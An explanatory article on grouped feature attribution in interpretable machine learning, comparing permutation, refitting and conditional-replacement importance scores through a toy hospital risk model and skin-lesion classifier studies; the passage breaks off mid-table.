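# Finding which groups of features drove a model's output, and what this shows about the phenomenon modelled

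## What a high-level fact about a model is

Interpretability is the study of what a trained machine-learning model relies on to produce its outputs. Many models are too large for anyone to follow their calculations step by step, but researchers can still establish coarser facts about them. For instance, they might find that a lender's model rejected an applicant mainly because of her debts and income taken together, and that her postcode hardly mattered. Engineers use such findings to judge whether a model is safe to use. Scientists have the more ambitious aim of finding out what a model that predicts disease well may have learned about disease.

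### Models, features and outputs

In this field, a model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program compares the function's outputs with known answers on a large set of examples and changes the weights a little at a time until the outputs and answers agree well. The weights then stay fixed, and the trained model can process new cases. Each input variable, such as a pixel, a word or the result of a blood test, is called a feature. A feature group is a set of features that an analyst treats as one unit. The output may be a label, a probability or a score.

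The data come from a phenomenon, which *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) defines as a real-world process whose aspects of interest random variables can describe. For a model that predicts patients' illnesses, the phenomenon is how those illnesses develop. For a skin-cancer classifier, it is the disease and how it appears on the skin.

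Such a classifier takes a photograph of a mole, usually taken through a dermoscope (a magnifying instrument for examining the skin), and outputs a number for how likely the mole is to be a melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer. *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues, 2019) used images of 299 by 299 pixels, so each contained about 89,000 pixels, none of which means much alone.

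Some dermatologists lay a ruler beside a mole for scale, or mark the spot with ink, when photographing it. *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (2026) lists both, along with hairs and dark circular borders, among the defects of ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 images for training skin classifiers. It is therefore reasonable to ask whether any classifier trained on such images relies on the mole or the ruler.

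### What the fact leaves out

A high-level fact about a model is a true statement about what the model relies on that leaves out how it computes its output. For example, "The classifier relies on the mole and not on the ruler beside it" is a high-level fact if it is true.

A neural network, the usual kind of model for images, consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. A network with hundreds of layers can have hundreds of millions of weights (Sullivan, *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*). A complete account of the computation would include every weight, but a reader could study it at length without learning whether rulers affect the output.

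The individual weights in a neural network can also lack a meaning of their own. Freiesleben and colleagues compare two models of the same data on Portuguese school pupils. The first is a straight line that predicts a mathematics grade, on a scale from 0 to 20, as 10.46 plus 0.77 times the number of points by which the pupil's Portuguese grade exceeds the average. The 0.77 means that two pupils one point apart in Portuguese have predicted mathematics grades 0.77 points apart. The second is a three-layer neural network that uses all the available information about each pupil. It predicts better, with a mean squared error (the average squared gap between predicted and actual grade) of 8.9 instead of 16.0. But a high value for one of its weights may raise the predicted grade, lower it or do nothing, depending on the rest of the network. No single weight corresponds to anything about pupils,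 so finding out what the predictions rest on requires studying the network as a whole.

The details of a computation can also vary without changing anything of interest. Sullivan illustrates this with the factorial, the product of all whole numbers from 1 up to a given number. One program keeps a running product, while another first expands the full chain of multiplications and then works back through it. Both return 5,040 for 7, and a climate scientist whose model needs factorials has no reason to care which one it uses.

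A high-level fact about a model may leave out details, but it must not misstate anything. *Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI* compares some explanation methods with idealised scientific models, which misrepresent their target in certain respects and can still give a high degree of understanding. That may be a good defence of those methods, but the standard for a high-level fact is stricter.

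Several high-level facts can be true of the same model. Lecturers at Carnegie Mellon University point out that partial explanations of the same prediction can all be correct while conveying different information. For example, a classifier could rely on the mole more than on the ruler, and on the mole's border more than on its colour.

### Attributions, local and global

Claiming that one feature group contributed more than another requires numbers. An attribution is a number for how much a feature or feature group contributed to an output, or to the accuracy of a model's predictions. In a saliency map, a familiar form of attribution, a method gives every pixel a score, and software displays the scores as a heat map over the photograph.

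A feature can be said to have "contributed" to an output in more than one sense, and lecturers at the University of Pennsylvania warn that a feature's "importance" is ambiguous. One common method scores a pixel by its gradient, which is how fast the output changes when the pixel's value changes very slightly. If the mole has already pushed the predicted probability of melanoma close to 1, the output may barely change when its pixels change slightly, so their gradients are near zero, even though the output would fall sharply if the mole were absent. Both measurements are valid, but they measure different kinds of contribution, and an attribution is hard to interpret until one knows which kind it measures.

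Questions about a model also differ in scope. A local question is about one decision, such as whether the ruler raised the score of a particular photograph. A global question is about the model's behaviour over a whole population of inputs, such as whether rulers raise scores across all the photographs that a clinic takes in a year. A doctor who must diagnose a single patient needs a local answer, while an engineer who wants to know whether an image classifier discriminates by race needs a global one (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019, *Interpretable machine learning*).

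A global answer and an answer about a single case can't replace each other. A ruler may have no effect on a classifier's output for nearly every photograph, yet cause a serious error for one patient. Global answers also depend on the population. If a clinic never uses rulers, they contribute nothing to the classifier's results there, but they may still affect its results at another clinic.

### True of the model, and informative about the world

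We can ask whether a statement of this kind is true of the model and, separately, what it shows about the phenomenon. People easily confuse the two questions, and Freiesleben and colleagues complain that interpretability research often does so by conflating auditing a model with scientific inference.

Murdoch and colleagues call success on the first question descriptive accuracy, the degree to which an interpretation objectively captures the relationships a model has learned. They distinguish it from predictive accuracy, which is how well the model approximates the relationships in the data. Predictive accuracy bears on the second question, since a model that fits badly is unlikely to reveal much about the world, but it does not settle that question. If rulers appear with melanomas as often in the test photographs as in the training photographs, a classifier that relies on the ruler will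 score well on the test.

Even the first question can be hard to answer. *CAMEO* (2026), a paper on diagnosing skin conditions, describes an image collection in which a ruler repeatedly appears in the upper right corner, and the heat maps kept highlighting it. The paper attributes this to the mapping method's strong response to sharp, high-contrast edges, and sets the map's scores in that corner to zero. That explanation may be right, but we would also expect the map to highlight the ruler if the classifier relied on it, so we cannot tell from the map alone which is the case.

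An experiment can do better by changing only the ruler. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) digitally added six rulers from different manufacturers to images of 130 moles, 107 of them benign and 23 melanomas. They ran the images without rulers and the six sets with rulers through a commercial classifier. It correctly classified 87.9% of the benign moles as benign when there was no ruler, but only between 0% and 43.9% with four of the six rulers. Since the moles were the same throughout, the rulers must have caused the drop.

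The result also shows that a high-level fact needs careful wording. "This classifier relies on rulers" is too broad, because only four of the six ruler designs caused a significant drop. No ruler significantly changed the share of melanomas the classifier detected, but with only 23 melanomas, the study could easily have missed a moderate change.

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2021), in *Skin Deep Unlearning*, showed how training can produce this kind of reliance. They removed training images of benign moles with rulers and duplicated those of melanomas with rulers, so that a ruler became a good sign of cancer. They then measured the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen melanoma above a randomly chosen benign mole (0.5 is guessing). It was 0.999 on clean test images and 0.831 on the same images with rulers added. A model can therefore score almost perfectly on clean images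 and still rely strongly on rulers. Because the researchers skewed the training data deliberately, these figures don't show how common the fault is.

A third experiment does not quite answer the first question. Bissoto and colleagues covered the moles with black boxes, then trained and tested networks on what was left. In the most severe version, the box was 250 by 250 pixels and hid about 70% of the picture. With no information about the mole remaining, a network still reached an AUC above the 0.67 that dermatologists had achieved on a benchmark of other photographs. A classifier's accuracy therefore does not prove that it examines the mole. But these networks learned from the covered pictures, so the experiment shows only that the surroundings of a mole carry information about the diagnosis in these collections. To find out whether a network trained on whole pictures uses that information,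 one would have to test that network.

Even if we know for certain which groups of features drove a model's output, what this shows about the phenomenon modelled remains an open question. Teaching material from the Alan Turing Institute gives a simple example. A model predicts the top speed of cars from their colour, their number of doors and whether they are convertibles, and it is very accurate for green two-door convertibles. Analysts find that all three features are important to the prediction, but none of them explains why such cars are fast.

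It may be true that the classifier relies on the ruler, but no one concludes that rulers cause melanoma. At most, the finding is a clue about the photographs; perhaps dermatologists more often measure the moles that worry them. When the classifier relies on a mole's appearance, the step from model to disease feels natural, but only because doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer. Sullivan argues that this kind of evidence from outside the model, not the legibility of the weights, determines how far a model can help anyone understand a phenomenon.

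### A model small enough to check by hand

With a real classifier nobody knows the correct answers in advance, which makes it awkward to compare methods of attribution. A toy model avoids the difficulty. Imagine a hospital that computes a patient's risk score s from three inputs:

s = 6·max(a1, a2) + 3b + b·max(a1, a2)

Every input is 0 or 1. The inputs a1 and a2 are the results of two blood tests for the same inflammation, with 1 for a positive result. The input b is 1 if a specialist clinic referred the patient. The expression max(a1, a2) is the larger of the two test results, so it equals 1 if either test is positive. A patient gets 6 points for inflammation, whether one test detects it or both do, 3 points for a referral, and 1 more point for having both inflammation and a referral.

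The blood tests in the formula duplicate each other, and the last point comes from the referral and the inflammation together. Both complications also occur in real data.

For a patient whose three inputs are all 1, the table gives the score when only the listed inputs keep their value and the rest change to 0.

| Inputs that keep their value | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| a1 | 6 |
| a2 | 6 |
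| b | 3 |
| a1 and a2 | 6 |
| a1 and b | 10 |
| a2 and b | 10 |
| a1, a2 and b | 10 |

A 0 here means a negative test or no referral, not a missing value, so the row for a1 and b gives the score of a referred patient whose second test was negative. Because each input has only two possible values, the eight rows cover every patient the model could process. A programmer could replace the formula with a lookup in the table. The computation would take entirely different steps, but every high-level fact about the score would still hold, for example that once one blood test is positive, the other makes no difference.

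Anyone can therefore use the table to check a claim about what this model's score relies on, but the table doesn't explain why referred patients should be at greater risk. A referral is a doctor's decision, not a process in the patient's body, and the doctor may have acted on signs that the model has no input for. Sullivan describes a real case like this in Deep Patient, a neural network trained on the medical records of over 700,000 people to predict future illness. It predicted uncomplicated diabetes poorly, though this should have been easy. Its developers hypothesized that because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, the frequency of the tests did little to distinguish the patients who would develop it. If so, some of the network's success with other diseases may have come from records of what earlier doctors had thought worth testing.

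## How features are put into groups

Suppose an analyst takes the hospital patient whose three inputs are all 1 and changes the inputs to 0 one at a time. The analyst would conclude that neither blood test mattered, but changing both together lowers the score from 10 to 3. Changing either test alone is therefore the wrong way to measure how much inflammation contributes.

### Why single features are often the wrong unit

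Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2024) point out in *The FIX Benchmark* that a score for one pixel or one token (a word or fragment of a word that a language model processes) tells people little, because they understand images through regions and documents through phrases.

Programmers often turn a categorical variable such as blood type into several inputs, one per category, of which exactly one is 1 and the rest are 0 (one-hot encoding). Changing the 1 to 0 produces a patient with no blood type, and the training data contained no such patient. If a model forecasts electricity demand from time-lagged inputs, such as demand on each of the past seven days, removing Tuesday's figure may make the forecast only slightly worse because Monday's and Wednesday's carry much of the same information. Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2021), in *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot*,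 list both kinds of data among those where interpreting single features can mislead.

The blood-test problem is one case of a general problem with near-duplicate measurements. Conditional importance, a common measure, is how much a feature adds once all the others are known. Chamma, Thirion and Engemann (2023) explain in *Variable Importance in High-Dimensional Settings Requires Grouping* that if two features are almost copies, each adds almost nothing, and that the measure is undefined for exact copies. *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (2013) describes a simulation with four sets of 5 correlated variables and two sets of 15, in which every variable was equally predictive. A procedure that selected variables by their individual scores mainly chose from the small sets first and chose too few from the large sets.

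Even the way a single quantity is coded can change how important it appears. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) gives an example from US survey data, using SHAP, a widely used attribution method. When the researchers replaced exact ages with age bands, age ranked lower among the features for one person.

### Groups from domain knowledge

The most direct way to group features is by what people already know about them. Neuroscientists can group brain measurements by region or network, and geneticists can group genes by the biological pathway they act in. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) describes gene expression data, which often have extremely many features, as a natural case for grouping.

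Chen, Chen and Ye (2024), in *Why Groups Matter*, use an example from credit scoring. A lender might record how many of a customer's payments are less than three months overdue and how many are more than three months overdue. It could instead record the total number of overdue payments and the number more than three months overdue. Both versions hold the same information, and a programmer can rewrite a model that uses one version to use the other without changing any output. Late payments as a whole should therefore get the same attribution in both versions.

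Adding up the attributions of single features does not guarantee that a group gets the same share however its information is recorded. In their example, a customer has 40 long-overdue payments, no short ones, and a high value on a third input unrelated to late payments. Either the long-overdue payments or the third input alone raises the predicted probability of default from nearly 0 to nearly 1. The Shapley value, a contributor's average added value over all orders in which contributors can be added, gives 1/2 to each, so late payments get 1/2. In the second version of the records, the total count and the long-overdue count are each sufficient alone, so there are three sufficient inputs with 1/3 each, and late payments get 2/3. If the analyst treats late payments as one contributor, they get 1/2 in both versions.

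### Groups from the data

When nobody knows which features belong together, an analyst can use a clustering program to find candidate groups. In hierarchical clustering, each feature starts in its own group. The program repeatedly merges the two most strongly correlated groups until no correlation between groups exceeds a threshold the analyst set.

For the hospital's model, such a program would probably merge the two blood tests first, since they detect the same inflammation. But if the specialist clinic mainly accepts patients whose first test was positive, that test might correlate more strongly with the referral than with the second test, and the program would group it with the referral instead. The program groups inputs by how they vary across patients, without using any information about how the model combines them.

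### Groups that a model learns

A model can also learn the groups during training. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) starts from a weakness of models that add up a separate contribution for each feature. Suppose the correct output is the product of two inputs, both equal to 1. The product is 0 when only one input is switched on and 1 when both are. Separate contributions can't fit this, because each would have to be 0 and their sum would have to be 1. A single contribution for the pair, counted only when both inputs are on, fits exactly.

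You et al. prove more generally that, for any polynomial with m terms, m groups are enough to remove the error. In their calculations, the smallest achievable error for models with one contribution per feature grew roughly exponentially with the number of features. They attribute this error to correlated features, but the polynomials in their proofs multiply features together, and features can interact this way without being correlated.

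Their method, Sum-of-Parts, converts an existing classifier into one that works with groups. For images, it has four steps:

1. A trained component scores the patches of an image and puts the top 20% into a group. It does this up to 20 times with different scores, so the groups can overlap.
2. The original classifier, its weights frozen, processes each group with the rest of the image blanked out.
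3. A second trained component gives each group a weight, which is often 0.
4. The weighted sum of the classifier's outputs is the final output.

Nobody tells the program what the groups should be. Training adjusts the two new components only to make the final output correct.

On a set of object photographs, Sum-of-Parts had an error rate of 26.7%, the lowest of the group-based methods that You and colleagues compared. The next best had 30.6%, and the original classifier had 9.7%. The weighted sum shows exactly how the converted model combines its groups, but that model makes nearly three times as many errors as the original, so a finding about its groups may not hold for the original. The component that picks the patches could also classify the image itself and reveal the answer through a group's outline. To test this, You and colleagues trained a separate network to guess the class from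 the outlines alone, and it did no better than chance.

They also applied the method to simulated maps of matter in the universe. The learned groups matched voids (sparse regions) and clusters (dense ones) better than rival methods' groups did. Voids contributed an average of 50.7% to predictions of the average density of matter, and clusters contributed 34.0%. Cosmologists already reason in terms of voids and clusters, so they can use these figures more easily than scores for pixels.

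The FIX benchmark measures how well groups match experts' units, using six datasets from cosmology, psychology and medicine. For images of gallbladder surgery, surgeons had outlined the organs. A group's score is the area it shares with the best-matching outline, divided by the total area the two cover. Each pixel receives the average score of the groups that contain it, or 0 if none does, and the final score is the average over all pixels. Where no outlines existed, the researchers worked with experts on a formula for scoring groups. On the maps of matter, for instance, a group scores well if it contains only void or only cluster.

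The results should be read with some caution. On the surgery images, a large model built to outline objects scored 0.364, while a single group containing the whole picture scored 0.465, even though such a group would be useless for finding out which part of the picture mattered. The formula gives it a score equal to the share of the picture that the largest outlined region covers. On chest X-rays, the best method joined similar neighbouring pixels and scored 0.342, against 0.215 for the whole picture. But the "expert" outlines for the X-rays came from another trained model, because Jin and colleagues could find no dataset with both diagnoses and anatomical outlines.

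Jin and colleagues acknowledge that experts may disagree about the right units. A model also might not use the experts' units. For example, groups that perfectly matched a dermatologist's units might merge a ruler in a skin photo with the background, because the ruler is not part of the skin. Yet Winkler and colleagues found that rulers strongly affected a commercial classifier.

### Unimportant features in important groups

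Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2025), in *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups*, studied how much a group can matter when its members seem not to. A generalized additive model reads off a contribution for each feature from a fitted curve and adds the contributions up, sometimes with extra terms for pairs. The usual importance of a feature is the average size of its contribution over the training data, ignoring the sign. For a group G of k features, Bosschieter and colleagues add the contributions within each case before ignoring the sign:

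I(G) = average over cases of |f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fk(xk)|

If two features contribute 2 and 1 in some case, the group's contribution has size 3, but if they contribute 2 and −2, it has size 0. A group's importance therefore never exceeds the sum of its members' importances.

Their first dataset covers 1,396 visits by 521 people aged 12 to 18. The model predicted negative valence, a measure of depressive symptoms such as fear and sadness, from 23 brain-scan features and 131 other measurements. Five of the nine groups were more important than emotional stability, the most important single feature. Life events and childhood trauma formed the most important group, but only five of its features ranked among the top twenty individually. Much of the group consists of twelve highly correlated measures of life events, one for each combination of chronic or not, controllable or not, and positive,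 negative or ambiguous in outcome. The software splits a shared signal evenly between correlated features, so each measure looked minor. Some other programs for additive models give the whole signal to one feature, so whether a feature in a group looks unimportant depends partly on how the model was trained.

Two rankings based on permutation, which shuffles a group's values between cases, also put life events and personality in the top two places, though in the opposite order. Tests of memory and reasoning came third in the new ranking but fifth and seventh in the others. Bosschieter and colleagues favour their own ranking partly because it fits the literature on depression. That fit makes the ranking more plausible as a claim about depression, but it does not show that the ranking describes the model better.

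The second dataset covers 105,336 hip-replacement patients in Pennsylvania, 0.3% of whom died within 90 days. A group of neighbourhood features, such as median income, education and the share of people living alone, was about eight times as important as race for predicting death, and more important than age and sex combined. This comparison depends heavily on how the features were grouped. The researchers pooled the neighbourhood features but scored race, sex, age, other illnesses and place of discharge separately, and a group of all these patient-level features might have scored much higher than any one of them.

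The measure can also give a low score to a group of features that the model relies on heavily. For example, age may raise a patient's predicted risk while medication lowers it, and older patients tend to take more medication. The two contributions then nearly cancel in most patients, so a group made up of both features gets a score close to 0.

### The partition changes the answer

A partition divides the features into groups that do not overlap. Three features have only five partitions, so we can try them all on the hospital's model. The table shows how far the score falls from 10 when we change one group's features to 0 and leave the other features at 1.

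| Partition | Loss for each group |
|---|---|
| {a1}, {a2}, {b} | 0, 0, 4 |
| {a1, a2}, {b} | 7, 4 |
| {a1, b}, {a2} | 4, 0 |
| {a2, b}, {a1} | 4, 0 |
| {a1, a2, b} | 10 |

When the blood tests are grouped together, they contribute 7 and the referral contributes 4. If the first test is grouped with the referral instead, that group contributes 4 and the second test contributes nothing. A reader who saw only the second grouping could not tell that inflammation contributes more than the referral.

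Every number in the table is correct. Each gives the effect of changing certain inputs together, and the partition determines which ones. So "the blood tests contributed most" is incomplete until we know whether the analyst counted the tests as one unit or two and how the other inputs were grouped.

### Overlapping and unequal groups

Groups can also share members, as when a gene belongs to two pathways. The group attributions may then no longer add up to the correct total. Suppose three features have attributions of 3, 3 and 4, and the second feature belongs to two groups, one with each of the others. The groups get 6 and 7, which add up to 13 instead of 10 because the second feature is counted twice. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* proposes putting any ungrouped features into a residual group and rescaling all the groups to restore the correct total. However,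 a group's rescaled attribution depends partly on which other groups the analyst included.

Near-duplicate features can also make the choice between groups almost random. Au and colleagues simulated three groups of ten features, the second almost a copy of the first, and repeatedly ran a procedure that adds the most useful group at each step. In 100 runs, it started with the first group 46 times and the second 54 times, and it always added the third group next.

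Groups of different sizes are also hard to compare. Chamma and colleagues review three simple ways to build a group's score from its members' scores. The sum tends to be higher for large groups, the average is low for a group with a few important members among many useless ones, and the maximum reflects only one member. *Grouped variable importance with random forests and application to multiple functional data* (2014) suggests dividing a group's importance by its size when the aim is to select small groups first. Au and colleagues show that this can reverse a ranking. In their simulation, one group had six features, two of which affected the outcome, and the other had two features, one of which affected it equally strongly. The larger group was about twice as important, but the smaller one ranked higher after dividing by size. That ranking may suit an engineer who must pay for every measurement,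 but not someone asking which group the model relied on more.

Groups of equal size and equal real influence can get different scores. Au and colleagues gave three groups the same effect on an outcome but varied how strongly the features within each group correlated. In a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, the least correlated group was on average less than half as important as the most correlated one under the permutation-based measures. The forest's trees also used features from the most correlated group more often for their first split. The scores may therefore have correctly described what the forest relied on but misrepresented the process that generated the data.

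### Choosing groups after seeing the results

Bosschieter and colleagues see it as an advantage that analysts can define groups after training, without changing the model. But analysts can then also try many partitions and publish the one with the most striking result, and even ten features can be partitioned in 115,975 ways. That risk was smaller in the study of depressive symptoms, because earlier researchers had already ranked eight of the nine groups on the same data.

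Analysts can use a clustering program to choose the groups from the data. *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (2020) recommends measuring groups when features are correlated, but warns that estimating the groups from data requires further work to keep confidence intervals valid. One precaution is to form the groups on one part of the data and measure their importance on another.

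That precaution guards against chance patterns, but not against choosing a partition to get a preferred result. Although the losses in the hospital's table contain no sampling error, an analyst who wanted to play down the blood tests could still report only the partition {a1, b}, {a2}. Fixing the groups before measuring, or publishing the results for several reasonable partitions, would prevent this.

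## Measuring what is lost when a group is removed

After choosing the groups, an analyst must decide what removing one means. Most models can't run with an input missing, so another value has to take its place. In the hospital's tables, that value was always 0. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) describes two common alternatives to a fixed value. Marginal replacement draws the removed values from the data without regard to the remaining features, while conditional replacement draws values that fit those features. Both average the model's output over many draws. Another option is to train a new model without the group.

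### Four scores for a group

The hospital's tables showed how a removal changed one patient's score. The global scores in this section measure how much a model's error rises over a whole population when the model can no longer use a group.

Au and colleagues describe four such measures. In the formulas below, G is a case's values on the group and R is its values on the other features. A prime marks values from another case, drawn at random, and G′ and R′ come from the same case when they appear together. The trained model is f. fR and fG are new models, trained on only the other features or only the group, and f0 always predicts the average outcome. The average error is err, preferably measured on cases not used in training.

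| Score | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Permute the group | err f(G′, R) − err f(G, R) | How much does this model's accuracy depend on the group when all other features are intact? |
| Permute the rest | err f(G′, R′) − err f(G, R′) | How much accuracy does this model get from the group when all other features are scrambled? |
| Refit without the group | err fR(R) − err f(G, R) | How much accuracy would we lose if we never collected the group? |
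| Refit with the group alone | err f0 − err fG(G) | How much better than guessing the average can a model do with only this group? |

To permute a group, a program measures the model's error on a set of test cases, then shuffles the group's columns as a block, so that each case receives another case's complete set of values for the group. It measures the error again without changing the model. The score is the rise in error, averaged over several shuffles. Moving the columns as a block preserves the relations inside the group. Shuffling the group's two blood tests separately would create patients with contradictory results.

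To permute the rest of the features instead, the program shuffles all the features, then restores each case's own values for the group and records how far the error falls. Au and colleagues see limited use for this score by itself, but they need it to calculate Shapley values for groups.

Refitting without a group means running the same training procedure on the remaining features. The new model can learn to use other features in the group's place, so the score measures what the training procedure can achieve with the data, not what the original model relied on. A refitted model therefore can't explain why a lender's existing model rejected an applicant. Refitting also requires at least one training run per group, while permutation requires none. This is often feasible with a handful of groups instead of thousands of features.

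### The hospital's model over a population

To see how the scores differ, suppose the hospital's two blood tests always agree. Half the patients test positive, half have a referral, and test results are independent of referrals. The outcome is the model's own score, so the model starts with no error. With squared error, the four scores are as follows.

| Group | Permute the group | Permute the rest | Refit without the group | Refit with the group alone |
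|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 10.625 | 10.125 | 0 | 10.5625 |
| a1 and a2 | 21.25 | 21.125 | 10.625 | 10.5625 |
| b | 6.25 | 6.125 | 3.125 | 3.0625 |

When the program permutes both tests together, half the patients receive a result different from their own. Their score is wrong by 6 points if they have no referral and by 7 if they have one. The squared errors, 36 and 49, average 42.5 for these patients, so the average over all patients is 21.25. A wrong referral changes the score by 3 or 4 points, so the same calculation gives 6.25 for b.

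A model refitted without the tests can only predict the average score for each referral status, which is 3 for patients without a referral and 6.5 for those with one. Its predictions are off by 3 points for every patient without a referral and by 3.5 for every patient with one, so its average squared error is 10.625, half the 21.25 that permutation gives. Permutation makes the predictions for half the patients wrong by the full 6 or 7 points, whereas refitting makes all the predictions wrong by half as much, and squaring gives large errors more weight. Hooker and Mentch (2019) prove in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that the same factor of two appears in linear models. A permutation score therefore should not be compared directly with a refitting score, even for the same group of features.

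The extra point for patients who have both inflammation and a referral causes the small differences between the first two columns, and between the last two columns in the rows for both tests and for b. Scores that start from the full model include the loss of that point, while scores that start from nothing leave the point out because no group adds it on its own.

The results in the row for a1, the first test, seem to conflict. A model with only the first test does as well as one with both, and refitting the model without the first test does not raise the error, because the second test carries the same information. Yet permuting the first test raises the error by 10.625, more than permuting the referral does.

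### Inputs that never occur

When the program permutes only a1, half the patients end up with two tests that disagree. If the first test changes from positive to negative, the second is still positive and the model's score stays the same. If the first test changes from negative to positive, the score rises by 6 or 7 points. The squares of these rises average 42.5, and a quarter of the patients are affected, which gives 10.625. All of this 10.625 comes from patients with one positive and one negative test, a combination that doesn't occur in the population.

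Hooker and Mentch call this extrapolation, and they consider it the main reason permutation scores mislead when features depend on each other. If a medical model uses both sex and pregnancy status, permuting pregnancy status creates as many records of pregnant men as of pregnant women. The training data contained no pregnant men, so the model's output for them depends on how the training method extrapolates to cases without data.

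They demonstrated the effect with an outcome that depended only on one feature, x1, plus a little noise. A second feature, x2, had no influence on the outcome but had a correlation of 0.9 with x1. They trained random forests on 200 cases each. Near the data, the forests' predictions depended almost entirely on x1. In the empty regions, where one feature was high and the other low, the predictions also changed with x2. Each tree in a forest predicts the average outcome of the training cases in some region, and a region that reaches into an empty corner can only contain cases from one end of the data. Permuting x2 moves many cases into those corners, so x2 appears important. Neural networks had a different problem. The predictions of 100 networks trained on such data differed more from one another as the inputs moved away from the data.

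A larger simulation used ten features and 2,000 cases. Five of the features had the same true effect, and two of those five were correlated at 0.9. Permutation ranked the correlated pair above the other three in both forests and neural networks, and often above a feature with a 20% larger effect. Linear regression ranked them correctly, because a fitted straight line continues in the same way outside the data. The problem therefore requires a flexible model as well as correlated features.

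The hospital could also rewrite its formula without changing any real patient's score. If it replaced max(a1, a2) with a2, permuting a1 would no longer raise the error. If it used a1 instead, permuting a1 would raise the error by 21.25. Lin and colleagues show that with marginal replacement, two models are guaranteed equal attributions only if they agree on all inputs, including impossible ones. With conditional replacement, agreement on realistic inputs is enough. This difference matters when a developer wants to hide which features a model relies on. Lin and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers altered models so that popular attribution methods no longer showed the models' reliance on sensitive features, and later work that uncovered such features with conditional replacement.

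Even so, 10.625 is a correct figure for the hospital's formula, which responds to the first test when the tests disagree. An engineer worried that a laboratory might mix up samples would want to know that. But the figure does not describe how the model behaves on the hospital's actual patients.

### Replacement values that fit

With conditional replacement, a patient whose second test is positive can only receive a positive first test, so replacing a1 changes nothing and its score is 0. The two tests together are independent of the referral, so their replacements can come from any patient, and the pair's score remains 21.25. The referral's score also remains 6.25. These scores are exactly twice those from refitting without the group. With squared error, the same holds for any model that predicts perfectly, provided the refitted model is the best possible one.

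Hooker and Mentch compared conditional permutation with three methods that train a new model: dropping the feature, permuting it before retraining, and redrawing it conditionally before retraining. In their simulations, all four methods ranked the features in nearly the same order, whether the model was a random forest, a neural network or a linear regression. They also used real data, training a random forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature appeared important under ordinary permutation but quite unimportant when they retrained the forest after permuting it, presumably because other features carried much of the same information.

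Researchers still criticise ordinary permutation. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) call unrestricted permutation methods flawed because of extrapolation errors, and propose replacements that include conditional measures.

However, conditional replacement requires knowing how the features depend on each other. We know this for the hospital example because we invented the patients. To remove a ruler from a photograph of a mole, a program would have to generate plausible skin in its place, and any error in that skin would affect the attribution. Lin and colleagues describe conditional replacement as more complex to estimate and more prone to error than the other options. They also show that conditional attributions can change sharply between two similar inputs if the replacement values that fit one are very different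 from those that fit the other.

A conditional score is also harder to interpret. A score of 0 for a1 means only that the first test adds nothing once the second is known, so the model may still use the first test.

### "True to the model" or "true to the data"

Researchers disagree about whether replacement should be conditional or marginal. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes both sides. Some researchers object that conditional replacement can give credit to features a model never uses, and others that marginal replacement tests the model on impossible inputs.

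Both objections apply to the hospital example. Suppose the programmers delete the second test from the formula and use only the first. The average score over all patients is 4.75, but among patients whose second test is positive it is 8, because their first test is positive too. A method that starts with no information and fills in the unknown features conditionally will therefore credit the second test with raising the score, although the formula no longer contains it. Conditional replacement can also give 0 to an input that the model does use, as it did with the original formula.

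Chen and colleagues found the same thing in health survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, yet conditional replacement gave it credit and gave the other features less than before. They suggest that developers who leave a sensitive feature out of a model could use conditional attributions to detect whether the model still depends on it indirectly, although they note that a simple check of correlations could do so too.

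Chen and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on the purpose, and support this with two experiments using Shapley values. The first concerned people who want to know how to get a loan. They trained a model on data from a lending site to predict who would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by attribution and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with the average value. The predicted risk fell much further when they followed the marginal ranking. They conclude that an explanation of a particular lender's decision should be true to the model.

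That conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment adds little support for it. In a linear model, a feature's marginal attribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. Setting the feature to its average changes the output by exactly this amount, so the marginal ranking does well on this test almost by definition.

In a second, more informative experiment, Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. They then trained a Lasso model, a linear model that tends to give weight to only a few features in each correlated set. Ranking genes by conditional attributions recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal ones. Chen and colleagues recommend attributions that are true to the data here, because a biologist choosing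 genes for further tests doesn't care which of several correlated genes the model used.

They also fitted an elastic net, a linear model that spreads weight over correlated features during training. Its marginal attributions recovered about as many of the genes as the conditional attributions had. Fitting it took seconds, while calculating the conditional attributions took six hours. A scientist who wants correlated features to share the credit can therefore build that into the model and still use an attribution method that shows what the model does.

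Grouping features can partly resolve the dispute. Marginal and conditional replacement give the same results when features are independent, as they do for the hospital's pair of tests and its referral. Au and colleagues point out that analysts can sometimes form groups that are independent of each other even when single features are not. However, the group scores do not show how the model treats each test separately. Real groups are also seldom fully independent, so some extrapolation usually remains.

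### What the scores show for correlated groups

A simulation by Au and colleagues shows how far the four scores can diverge. They made the second of three groups a near-copy of the first, and set the outcome to twice the factor behind those two groups, plus the factor behind the third and a little noise. They then trained a support vector machine, a flexible kind of model, on 1,000 cases and measured its squared error.

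| Group | Permute the group | Permute the rest | Refit without the group | Refit with the group alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.64 | 6.04 | −0.01 | 3.93 |
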